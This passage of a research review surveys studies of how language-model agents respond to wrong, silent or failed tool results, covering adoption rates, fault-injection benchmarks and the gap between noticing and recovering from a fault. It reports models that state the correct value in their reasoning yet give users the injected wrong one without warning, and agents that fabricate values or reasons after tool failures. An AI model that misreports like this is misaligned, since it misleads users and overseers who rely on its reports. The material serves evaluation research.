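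The size of the error had a weaker effect in the 2026 code test. Adoption fell only from 35.5% in the plausible condition, where the typical error was about 10%, to 24.5% in the large condition, where results were typically too big or too small by a factor of about 11.

The sign mattered more. Agents adopted 56.3% of the plausible wrong numbers that kept the correct sign and only 14.7% of those that flipped it. A positive number raised to a power can't be negative, and many of the models adopted between 48% and 50% of the corrupted powers. Models that accepted every positive wrong value and rejected every negative one would also adopt about half, because the researchers flipped half of the signs.

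This check seems to have failed for logarithms. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every corrupted logarithm, including the half with flipped signs. One problem was to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05. The answer can't be negative, because 2.5 raised to a negative power is less than 1. Recognizing this takes one more step than recognizing that a power of a positive number is positive.

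How often agents adopted plausible errors also depended on the operation. They adopted 13.0% of them in additions, 42.7% in multiplications and 57.1% in logarithms. The override rates were almost the same as the adoption rates, so the differences aren't just due to which problems the models could solve. A likely reason is that a wrong sum is easy to spot, while checking a logarithm to three decimals requires calculating it.

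In the search test, the most important factor was whether the wrong answer was of the type the question asked for. Agents adopted transplanted answers 12.6% of the time and invented ones 36.9% of the time. An agent asked to name a chancellor can rule out "11", but "Teslan Fengrave" could be someone who took office after the model's training ended.

### The right answer in the reasoning and the wrong one in the reply

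Some models notice the error and pass it on anyway. The researchers examined the reasoning that six models produced just before giving the injected value as their final answer. In the code test, the smaller of the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 88% of these runs and stated the correct value there in 73%. The larger one mentioned a conflict in 96% and stated the correct value in 64%.

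The figures for mentioned conflicts are less reliable than those for mentions of the correct value, because they include remarks about rounding or formatting. In 259 of 355 runs, the smaller Qwen model wrote down the correct value and then answered with the wrong one. It did not warn the user in any of the 355 runs.

Other models mentioned the correct value much less often. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 2 of 499 runs. But OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a doubt that the full text contains. Whether a developer can tell that an agent noticed a fault may therefore depend on which company's model the agent uses.

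Taken together, the 14 models rarely warned the user. Of 25,659 final answers that contained an injected value from a search or a code run, 1,085 (4.2%) included a warning that something might be wrong. Muse Glimmer gave 727 of these warnings, all in the search test, where it warned the user about half the time. For the other 13 models, the rate was 1.5%, so their users would usually have seen the wrong answer without learning of any doubts the model had.

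Agents also made more tool calls when the results were wrong, particularly in the code test, which suggests that they were checking. But repeating the calculation always returned the same wrong value, which could look like confirmation. The researchers tried prompts, reliability labels and further training to make agents accept fewer wrong results, with modest gains at best.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

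The researchers also gave six of the models the same wrong content in three ways: as a tool result, as a statement from the user, and as background text under a "Context" heading. The table shows adoption rates in per cent.

| Content | From the tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Document summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Calculation results | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

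The source of a wrong result made little difference for facts and summaries, but for calculations, agents adopted a wrong number about twenty times as often when it came from their own code.

One explanation is that trusting the tool is usually sensible. A Python interpreter almost never gets arithmetic wrong, and the agent wrote the code itself, so it had good reason to think it had run the right calculation. The agent has no similar grounds for trusting a number in a user's message. People also tend to believe a spreadsheet over their own mental arithmetic.

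The models may also have done less work when they had a tool. When a user gives a number, a model can do the calculation itself and compare, and these models usually get such calculations right. With an executor, it can hand the calculation over and copy the result. This would explain why facts and summaries show no such gap, because a model can't recompute a fact such as who the chancellor is. But it isn't the whole explanation, because the Qwen traces show that those models often had the correct value and still deferred to the tool.

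The instructions probably contributed too. In the code test, the prompt told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, which an agent could read as an instruction to report whatever the tool returned. The three conditions differed in tool access and conversation structure as well as in the source of the number, so the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes.

Testing an agent by typing wrong tool results into a prompt can greatly underestimate how often it accepts them. These six models would have appeared almost immune under that method, which Sun and colleagues used in 2024 with calculator outputs, but they adopted 40% of the errors when the errors came back through the agent loop.

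### When accepting the result is reasonable

An agent that ignored every tool would have an adoption rate of zero but would be useless. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own test, so they also included questions where the document was right and the model was wrong. A low adoption rate is meaningful only alongside the agent's accuracy when tool results are correct.

A high rate of accepting wrong results doesn't always mean the agent is making a mistake, especially with a search engine, because facts change after a model's training ends. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the holder of some office has changed since training, and the search engine is wrong 5% of the time. When the search result contradicts the model's memory, the search engine is right in about four cases out of five. For a historical fact that the model gets right 99% of the time, the same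 search engine is right in only about one conflict in six.

An agent with good judgment would therefore defer to search much more often on recent facts than on settled ones. The agents in the 2026 study deferred only slightly more often on recent facts. They adopted 76.6% of the wrong answers about fast-changing facts, 66.1% about slow-changing ones and 59.7% about facts that never change. On questions they could answer unaided, the rates were nearly the same: 56.1%, 53.6% and 53.9%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

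The altered results were unusually convincing. The researchers rewrote every passage that bore on the answer, so the search results were consistent with each other, and removed the correct answer from the web addresses. On the open web, an agent that looked further would often find a page with a different answer. These adoption rates measure how agents respond to a consistent false story, which is a harder test than one bad page among five.

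### Whether the agent had any reason to doubt

An adoption rate also doesn't show whether the agent had seen anything that contradicted the wrong value. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 versions, and recorded when contradicting evidence appeared in each run and when the agent first used the affected fact.

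In one test, the agent asked an airline's system to change a booking, and the system reported success but changed nothing. Looking up the booking afterwards would have shown the old flight. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent acted as though the change had gone through. In only 17 of those 101 runs had it looked at the unchanged booking first. In another 27 it looked only after using the false result, and in 57 it never looked.

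The three groups of agents made different mistakes and need different remedies. Agents that never checked the result need to be told, or forced, to do so. Those that checked and carried on regardless have trouble weighing evidence, and 14 of these 17 agents still stood by the false result at the end of the run.

Small changes to the tools had a large effect on whether agents checked a result. For four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted the agent to read the booking again. The agent then reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and in all 18 it had already used the false result. The number of runs in which the agent accepted the false result rose from 76 to all 115. The acceptance rate in this test therefore depended partly on the airline's software.

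Accepting another fault is harder to excuse. The researchers moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight and left the outbound date in the same tool result, so the agent needed no further lookup to see that the trip was impossible. In all 149 runs, across all five models, the agent used the false date.

These counts come from people and programs reading the transcripts, which is difficult to automate. But a developer can build a simpler version of this analysis into any fault-injection test by noting, for each fault, where the agent could have found the correct information and checking whether it looked there.

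### Errors that nobody injected

Injected errors are artificial, since a real predictor doesn't multiply its outputs by 1.5 and its mistakes cluster on unfamiliar inputs. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) instead tested agents on a predictor's natural errors. Their tool was a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items, and it sorted scientific papers into 40 subject areas using their citations. Its accuracy ranged from 30% on papers that mostly cited other subjects to 71% on papers that mostly cited their own subject.

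The agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the predictor 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. Its answers matched what it would have said without the tool only 17% to 37% of the time. The predictor could also return an anomaly score, meant to flag papers it had likely misclassified, and the agent had enough calls to request it. In 83% of cases, the agent made exactly one call.

Agreement with the tool rose with model size, from about 60% for a version with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for the one with 7 billion. These models are all small by current standards, and the prompt told them to consult the tool, so the result may not extend to stronger agents. Wang and Vemuri also calculated that picking the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy 12 to 22 points above the agent's. That is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by deferring to the tool, because it assumes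 a perfect judge of which answer to believe.

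## From noticing a fault to recovering from it

An adoption rate doesn't measure what the agent did before it answered. Suppose an agent calls a solubility predictor, which times out or returns an impossible logS of +3. The agent must first notice the fault, which means treating the result as a problem, and then change its plan, for instance by calling another predictor. If the new plan works, the agent recovers, meaning it ends where it would have ended without the fault. Some agents instead repeat the failed call until they run out of steps.

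### What a pass-or-fail score hides

Many tests of agents record only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that never noticed the +3 fails such a test, and so does an agent that noticed it but had no other predictor to call. Both get the same score, even though a range check would help the first agent and another tool would help the second.

Problems can also go unnoticed when a run succeeds. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) had teams of language-model agents answer questions about attached files. They ran each task once with the file contents intact and once with damage, such as swapped table columns or symbols inserted into numbers. The table shows how the damage changed the agents' steps and outcomes in 614 pairs of runs with three models.

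| | Same outcome as the undamaged run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar steps** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Different steps** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In the 40.3%, the agents worked around the trouble they ran into. With one damaged spreadsheet, they took nine steps instead of three but still reached the same answer, so a pass-or-fail score would show no effect. In the 15.3%, the agents took much the same steps as before but reached a different answer, so a developer who watched only their steps would have seen nothing unusual.

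The number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in a run doesn't separate these cases well either. The silently changed runs typically used as many tokens as the undamaged ones, while the runs that recovered used about 1.5 times as many. Only 16.3% of the runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens produced a correct answer.

### Four faults, measured stage by stage

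Kraishan measured each stage separately, using tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use in which agents work with simulated systems such as a file store, a travel-booking service and a car's controls. These systems are ordinary programs that store data, so Kraishan could compare the data at the end of each run.

Six models worked on 24 tasks, for 1,920 trials in total. In four conditions out of five, a layer of software between the agent and its tools injected one fault:

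- **Timeout:** the tool returned a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the tool became unavailable, and the agent got a message saying so.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejected the call because it no longer recognised one of the input names.
- **Silent error:** the call succeeded, but the result was wrong. The software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

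Another language model then read the tool result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told which trials contained faults. On 92 trials that Kraishan also labelled by hand, the model's labels matched Kraishan's 85.9% of the time. Kraishan left out 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

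| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool called three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Silent error | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors overall and 58.8% of the silent ones. The three explicit errors call for different responses, such as waiting, finding another tool or rewriting the request, but agents noticed them at almost the same rate. An agent can notice an explicit error just by reading the message, but it has to compare the result with something else, such as an earlier, longer version of the same list, to notice a silent one.

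*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, 2026) found an even sharper difference between results marked "error" and results marked "ok". The tool returned something unusable for all 1,024 questions, and a response counted as dishonest if the model stated a value that the result couldn't support or invented a reason for declining. No responses were dishonest when the status was "error", but the rate reached 45.3% when the status was "ok" and the value was empty, outdated or otherwise unusable.

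After a fault, agents in Kraishan's trials often called the same tool repeatedly, but they usually varied the calls. They called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but made three calls with identical inputs in fewer than 2%. Kraishan stopped every trial after 15 tool calls, and 27% of trials reached that limit, so some agents might have recovered with more calls.

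### Two runs without a fault often disagree

The 63.3% in the table's top row is the share of tasks on which two fault-free runs of the same model ended with identical stored data. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent may book a different flight or word a message differently on a second run. Agreement ranged from 84.4% for a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three of the other models.

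The recovery rates are best judged against this baseline, not against 100%. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, while a second fault-free run would have matched 63.3% of the time. The timeout therefore lowered the match rate by at most about 4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Retrying can get past a timeout but can't restore a missing tool, which was the only one of the four faults that clearly reduced recovery.

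The silent error also seems to have done almost no harm, with 60.4% recovery, but this is partly because of how Kraishan measured recovery. If the agent reads a false account balance and tells the user, the stored data doesn't change, so the run counts as recovered. The same would happen with a solubility lookup, since a wrong logS in the agent's report doesn't change the database.

### Noticing doesn't guarantee recovery

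Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't, but these rates combine different kinds of fault. Agents often missed silent errors but usually ended with the right data anyway. They nearly always noticed when a tool was missing, but often couldn't replace it.

Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. But some models both notice and recover more often, and when Kraishan adjusted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be chance. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a similar result from another test of nine models, where those better at rejecting bad results were not noticeably better at recovering from them.

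An expression of doubt can also be mistaken for a change of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote more hesitantly when its search results were misleading, but still followed the misleading pages. Runs with more hedging in the first step were more likely to fail.

### Reasoning models and a reminder to check

Kraishan's six models formed three pairs, one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it responds, and a non-reasoning model.

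Across 450 matched trials with faults, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often than the models they were paired with, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, which could be due to chance. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and only 4 points for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

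It would be surprising if thinking longer made a model worse at spotting errors, and the result may instead come from how Kraishan measured noticing. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent's message showed it. A reasoning model may have spotted the fault in its private reasoning and changed its plan without mentioning the fault, which would look like more changes of plan and less noticing. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the reasoning versions of the Qwen models adopted fewer wrong results, which fits this explanation, but Kraishan's data can't settle the question.

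In 480 of the trials, Kraishan also tried instructing the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Noticing rose by 0.6 points for the non-reasoning model and 2.5 points for the reasoning one, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. For silent errors alone, noticing fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

A one-line warning helped in Sun and colleagues' broken-calculator test, but those models had only one calculation to handle, while Kraishan's agents had to check each result during a longer task.

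### How many alarms are justified

If an agent notices 58.8% of silent errors, whether its alarms are worth acting on still depends on how often it raises one when nothing is wrong, and on how often the tools are wrong.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 tool results contain a silent error, so 20 are wrong and 980 are right. At Kraishan's rates, the agent flags about 12 of the wrong results (58.8% of 20) and 263 of the right ones (26.8% of 980). Only about 4% of its roughly 275 alarms are justified, and it misses about 8 of the 20 errors.

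In general, if *w* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that the agent flags and *f* the share of right results that it flags, then

justified share of alarms = *wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

With *d* = 0.588 and *f* = 0.268, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if more than 31% of results are wrong. Few people would keep using a tool with that error rate. If 2% of results are wrong, an alarm raises the chance that a particular result is wrong from 2% to about 4%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1%.

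The 4% justified share is probably too low. Kraishan had already excluded fault-free trials in which the tool call under review returned a genuine error, such as a failed login, and agents correctly acknowledged 90% of those errors. But some of the alarms counted in the remaining 26.8% false-alarm rate could still be reactions to real errors from earlier calls, and others could be mistakes by the model that judged the transcripts. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, the justified share would be 11%. Sampling error alone matters less, since the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate, 17.8% to 36.5%, gives a justified share between 3% and 6%.

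Given these figures, an agent that discarded every result it flagged would throw away 263 correct results to avoid 12 wrong ones. If it instead repeated the call or looked for a second source, it would make about 27% more calls, which may be acceptable when the calls take little time or money.

Reducing false alarms would help more than noticing more errors. If 2% of results are wrong, an agent that flagged every wrong result but still flagged 26.8% of correct ones would be right in only 7% of its alarms. For half of its alarms to be right, an agent that noticed no more errors than now could flag at most 1.2% of correct results. Fixed programs can get close to this. Panthi and Abdelfattah's automatic checker, which learns rules from correct runs, flagged 79.6% of silent errors and 1.39% of correct results on a set of simulated tasks. At the same 2% error rate, a little over half of its alarms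 would be right.

### Temporary and permanent faults

A fault that disappears on the next call is easier to recover from than one that stays. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that varies this separately from whether the fault announces itself. Its faults come in four combinations:

- An explicit, temporary fault is an error such as "service temporarily unavailable". The agent should call the tool again.
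- An explicit, permanent fault is an error such as "tool permanently removed". The agent should find another route or, if there isn't one, stop and say so.
- A silent, temporary fault is a result in the right format that makes no sense, such as a negative stock count. Calling the tool again returns a correct result.
- A silent, permanent fault is a nonsensical result that comes back on every call, so the agent has to find another route or stop.

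ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. A language model assembled each task as a chain or network of tool calls. The software then listed every valid way to complete the task, so an evaluator can tell whether an agent found a valid alternative route. Zhu and colleagues ran each task without a fault and with each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,000 test cases.

The nine models tested included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recovery rate is the share of faults the agent met and then handled properly, by retrying, taking another route or stopping when nothing else would work. The averages below come from runs in which the instructions warned the agent that tools might fail.

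| | Explicit error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary** | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| **Permanent** | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The average difference between explicit and silent errors is 37 points, and the separate cells help show where agents fail. The right response to a temporary fault is to call the tool again, whether or not the fault produces an error message. The 54-point drop across the top row therefore comes mainly from agents not recognising that something is wrong. Every fault in the left column comes with an error message, so noticing it should be easy. The 43-point drop down that column comes mainly from agents having to find another way to do the task.

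Most of ToolMaze's silent errors were fairly obvious, including results that broke physical laws, contradicted themselves or had nothing to do with the request. A careful reader could catch many of them without outside information, unlike a plausible but wrong logS of −2, so low recovery on these errors is hard to excuse.

Without the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when the tools worked and 26% when they had faults. The warning raised the second figure to 46%, and for silent temporary faults alone it raised the success rate from 7% to 43%. This is a much better result than Kraishan got from a one-line reminder. The ToolMaze instructions were more specific. They told agents to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and mentioned that other combinations of tools might work. ToolMaze's errors were also easier to spot.

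However, Zhu and colleagues used the warning only on runs that contained faults, so their data can't show whether it also led agents to reject correct tool results. The figures on false alarms make this a serious concern. Both versions of the instructions also forbade agents to replace a tool result with their own knowledge. This keeps that knowledge from affecting the scores but removes a fallback that a real agent might have.

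Task success rose much more with model size than recovery did. Among six models whose developers publish their parameters, each tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points more task success without faults and about 5 points more recovery, a ratio of 3.66. The six models come from several companies and differ in more than size, so the trend is loose, but it suggests that developers can't count on a larger model to handle faulty tools.

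### Where a tool call first goes wrong

A wrong answer may come from a misleading tool result or from an earlier mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool. To find the first point of failure within a single tool call, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, disturbed four parts of the process separately and ran 15,456 cases with seven models.

The average success rate was 97.9% without disturbance, 91.8% with confusing tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with unclear user requests, 68.8% with faults during execution and 45.5% with damaged tool results. No model reached 60% with damaged results. Zheng and colleagues traced nearly 92% of the failures with damaged results to wrong values in the agent's answer.

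Some of the damaged results had lost the information needed for a correct answer. Agents succeeded on 14.2% of cases with missing evidence, the hardest type. A human reviewer who checked a sample could recover the answer at least partly from the tool result in only 68.3% of cases, and in 35% of those with the most severe damage. The 45.5% therefore understates how well an agent could do when the right answer is still available.

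Within a single call, models noticed execution faults more often than they recovered from them. In cases with these faults, they correctly judged whether to retry 94.9% of the time and identified the type of failure 91.7% of the time, but gave the right final result 73.8% of the time.

### When a misleading result is worse than no result

If an agent doesn't notice a wrong result, the harm depends on what it would have done without the tool. The first five rows of the table give Zhang and colleagues' scores with correct, missing and misleading results. The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the answer's words match the correct ones, from 0 to 100, and the others are the percentage of correct answers.

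| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions spanning several Wikipedia pages (HotpotQA), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 14 |
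| Web search, six models from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* | 94.2 | 52.7 | at most 24.6 |
| Code execution, the same six models | 99.8 | 85.7 | at most 59.8 |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading results than with none. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Wikipedia questions, correct search results added 22.5 points to the model's score without search, and misleading ones took away 17.6. At those rates, a search tool that persistently misled the agent on more than 56% of questions would do more harm than good. A model that already knows more gains less from a tool and can lose more. For GPT-4o, the gain was only 13.1 points and the loss was 49.9, so the break-even point was about 21%.

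A better search engine didn't remove the effect. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool that could always find the right pages, its score rose to 54.9 with correct results but still fell to 4.8 with misleading ones. Misleading pages did slightly less damage when they were related to the question, with a score of 9.5.

GPT-4o may have collapsed because it ran out of steps, rather than simply because it believed false information. The misleading text in its test came from the wrong pages and had no false answer written into it. The model used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average, which suggests that it kept searching for something better instead of falling back on its own knowledge. Answering from its own knowledge would have earned a score of about 53.

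Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, but the last two rows of the table use newer models from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4. These agents gave the wrong value in 75.4% of the search runs, so they were right in at most 24.6%, less than half their score without a search tool.

The comparison is less tightly controlled than Zhang and colleagues', because the models answered without tools in a separate test. For all 14 models in the search test and 12 of the 14 in the code test, the maximum possible accuracy with wrong tool results was lower than the actual accuracy with no tool.

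### When later correct results repair the damage

These large losses come from tools that are repeatedly wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' recovery test, where only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, recovering about 86% of the loss. GPT-4o also coped well with one bad first result.

Another test of the same point used a simple statistical model to predict, from the first step of a run, whether Qwen2.5-7B would fail. The predictions scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When later searches returned correct pages, their score fell to 0.52, so an early wrong result no longer decided the outcome.

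Newer models can still fail after one bad result. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and replaced at most one tool result in each run with a plausible wrong one. Both models answered every graded problem correctly when no result was replaced, but with one wrong result, Haiku 4.5 got 72.4% right and Sonnet 5 got 81.5%. Repeating the call would have returned the correct value.

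Whether the agent checked mattered most. In versions of the test where checking was optional, agents that repeated the calculation, tried another method or called a verification tool gave the correct answer in 76 of 78 runs. Those that didn't check were right in 12 of 31. Agents may be more likely to check when an error is obvious, so the benefit of making them check every time might be smaller than this difference. The problems were also easy enough to solve mentally, and the study didn't test the models without tools.

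In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy from a single false source. They generated four miniature internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, organisations and events, which agents could search and read without limit. In one condition, the top result of the first search was a false article with made-up statistics or quotations. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though accurate articles that contradicted the false one were available throughout.

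The correct information was available, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' recovery test, but GPT-5 recovered far less, probably for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues' first result was a page about the wrong thing, so the agent still had to look for an answer, whereas Shah and Ozgur's article gave a specific, convincing one, and their agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted. GPT-5 also had little knowledge of its own to compare with the article, because Shah and Ozgur had removed every question that it answered correctly without tools in at least two of four attempts.

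## When agents disregard a correct result

The losses so far come from agents that believed a faulty tool, but agents also give wrong answers when the tool is right. Suppose a solubility predictor gives a correct logS of −4 for a compound that the model expects to be near −2. The wrong value can still reach the user in several ways:

- The agent never calls the predictor and answers −2 from prior knowledge.
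- It calls the predictor, reads −4 and answers −2 because its own reasoning had arrived there.
- It opens only part of a long output, or a different file, and misses the line with the −4.
- It replaces the −4 with a value that it remembers from a better-known compound.

An instruction to call the predictor would help only an agent that never calls it.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool. The simulated tool returns a value different from the one a model would plausibly remember, such as an unexpected share price, so an answer from memory is easy to recognise. The other 250 tasks provide the same tools but don't require them.

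Soni gave each answer to a tool task one of four labels, chosen by majority vote among a fixed program and two language models. An answer was a skipped call if the model made no valid call, an ignored result if the model called the tool but didn't use the returned value, a fabrication if the model added details that the tool had not returned, and clean tool use if the model called the right tool and used the result.

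Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use among 19 models, at 86.33%, and the average was 75%. Skipped calls accounted for 19.3 of the 25 points lost on average, ignored results for 4.8 and fabrications for 0.9. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Fabrication | Needless calls on the other 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
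| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini have almost the same total but lose points for different reasons. Qwen3.6-27B ignored fewer than 1% of the results it received, so its developers would gain most by getting it to call tools more often. GPT-5.4-mini called tools more often but ignored about 6% of its results.

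The smaller Llama model called a tool on nearly every question that didn't need one, but it ignored 38% of the results it received on questions that did. A model that calls tools readily can still fail to use their results.

Models also ignored results more often in some fields than in others. Among the 17 models that rarely made needless calls, the median rate of ignored results was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and company valuations compete with figures that models remember. Both rates come from the fixed program alone, which can also reject an answer that states the returned value in different words.

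Models outside the Llama family used most of the results they received. Wang and Vemuri found that their agents copied the output of a paper-sorting predictor almost every time. They conclude that developers have to build in a way for agents to decide when to consult a tool, because larger models don't develop this ability on their own.

### A model's own reasoning against its tool

Some models prefer their own reasoning to a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned 17, which is correct. The squared distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², and its minimum, at x² = 16, is 16 + 1 = 17. The model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

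The researchers used a language model to review more than 32,000 such runs. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the tested model's reasoning contradicted the tool, and in more than half of those contradictions the model followed its own reasoning. For each of the four models on each of the four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors followed a correct tool result that the model had ignored. These are shares of errors, so they don't show how often models ignore correct results overall.

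Xu and colleagues made models less likely to disregard correct results by measuring how confident the model had been while it wrote the code. If its average confidence passed a threshold, their software prompted it to accept the output. Otherwise, the software prompted it to reconsider. Accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The method suits a Python interpreter, whose output is usually wrong only when the code is wrong, but it would not detect when a predictor is used outside its validity domain.

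How often do a model's two sources disagree in the first place? Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, gave seven models questions from five public tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model answered every question twice, once with an instruction to use only its memory and once with an instruction to use only tools. If *f*(*q*) is the answer from memory and *f*(*q*; *T*) is the answer with a set of tools *T*, a conflict exists when

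*f*(*q*) ≠ *f*(*q*; *T*).

The table gives the share of all questions, in per cent, that led to a conflict, and which answer was right.

| Model | Conflicts | Only the tool-based answer right | Only memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
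| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

The seven rates average 39.9%, although the paper's text gives the average as 49.8%. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and other technical subjects, where precise calculation matters, and least common in the humanities and social sciences. On arithmetic and algorithmic tasks the rate often exceeded 70%.

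A tool-based answer can be wrong even when the tool is not, because the model may have called it badly or misread the output. That probably explains most of the last three rows. When Groq-Llama-3's memory and tool-based answer conflicted, its memory was right far more often, so preferring memory was the better policy for that model.

Cheng and colleagues then showed each model its two answers and asked it to settle the conflict. They define memory bias as the probability that the model keeps its answer from memory when the tool-based answer is right, and tool bias as the probability that it takes the tool-based answer when the one from memory is right. They report that the first four models in the table had memory biases of 37% to 42% and tool biases of 36% to 44%. The other three had memory biases of 16% to 51% and almost no tool bias.

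These bias figures probably don't measure what their definitions describe. For each model, the two biases add up to the share of questions on which its answers agreed, exactly for six models and to within 0.2 points for the seventh. For GPT-4o, 41.7 + 41.9 = 83.6. There is no reason for two probabilities about separate groups of conflicts to add up to that share. The conflict rates don't have this problem.

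None of the three remedies came close to removing the conflicts. A warning about misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Presenting the answers as someone's opinion lowered it by up to 6.1 points for some models and raised it slightly for others. Retrieving extra documents worked best, lowering the rate by 1.9 to 19.7 points, but left GPT-4o with a conflict rate of 11.5% and Groq-Llama-3 with 74.3%.

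One likely reason is that a warning doesn't tell the model which answer is right. In 30% of GPT-4o's conflicts and 53% of Groq-Llama-3's, neither the model's own answer nor the tool's was right, so even a perfect choice between them would have failed. The conflict rate is also an odd measure of success, because a model could bring it to zero by always repeating the tool's answer, even when it was wrong.

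### The right value in a file that the agent didn't open

An agent can compute the right answer and then miss it when reading the output. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. They asked 158 multiple-choice questions, such as what the pH is after a particular reaction step. PHREEQC's reports can exceed 800,000 characters, and many agent systems save long outputs to a file and let the agent open the parts it needs. The researchers compared this with pasting the report directly into the conversation.

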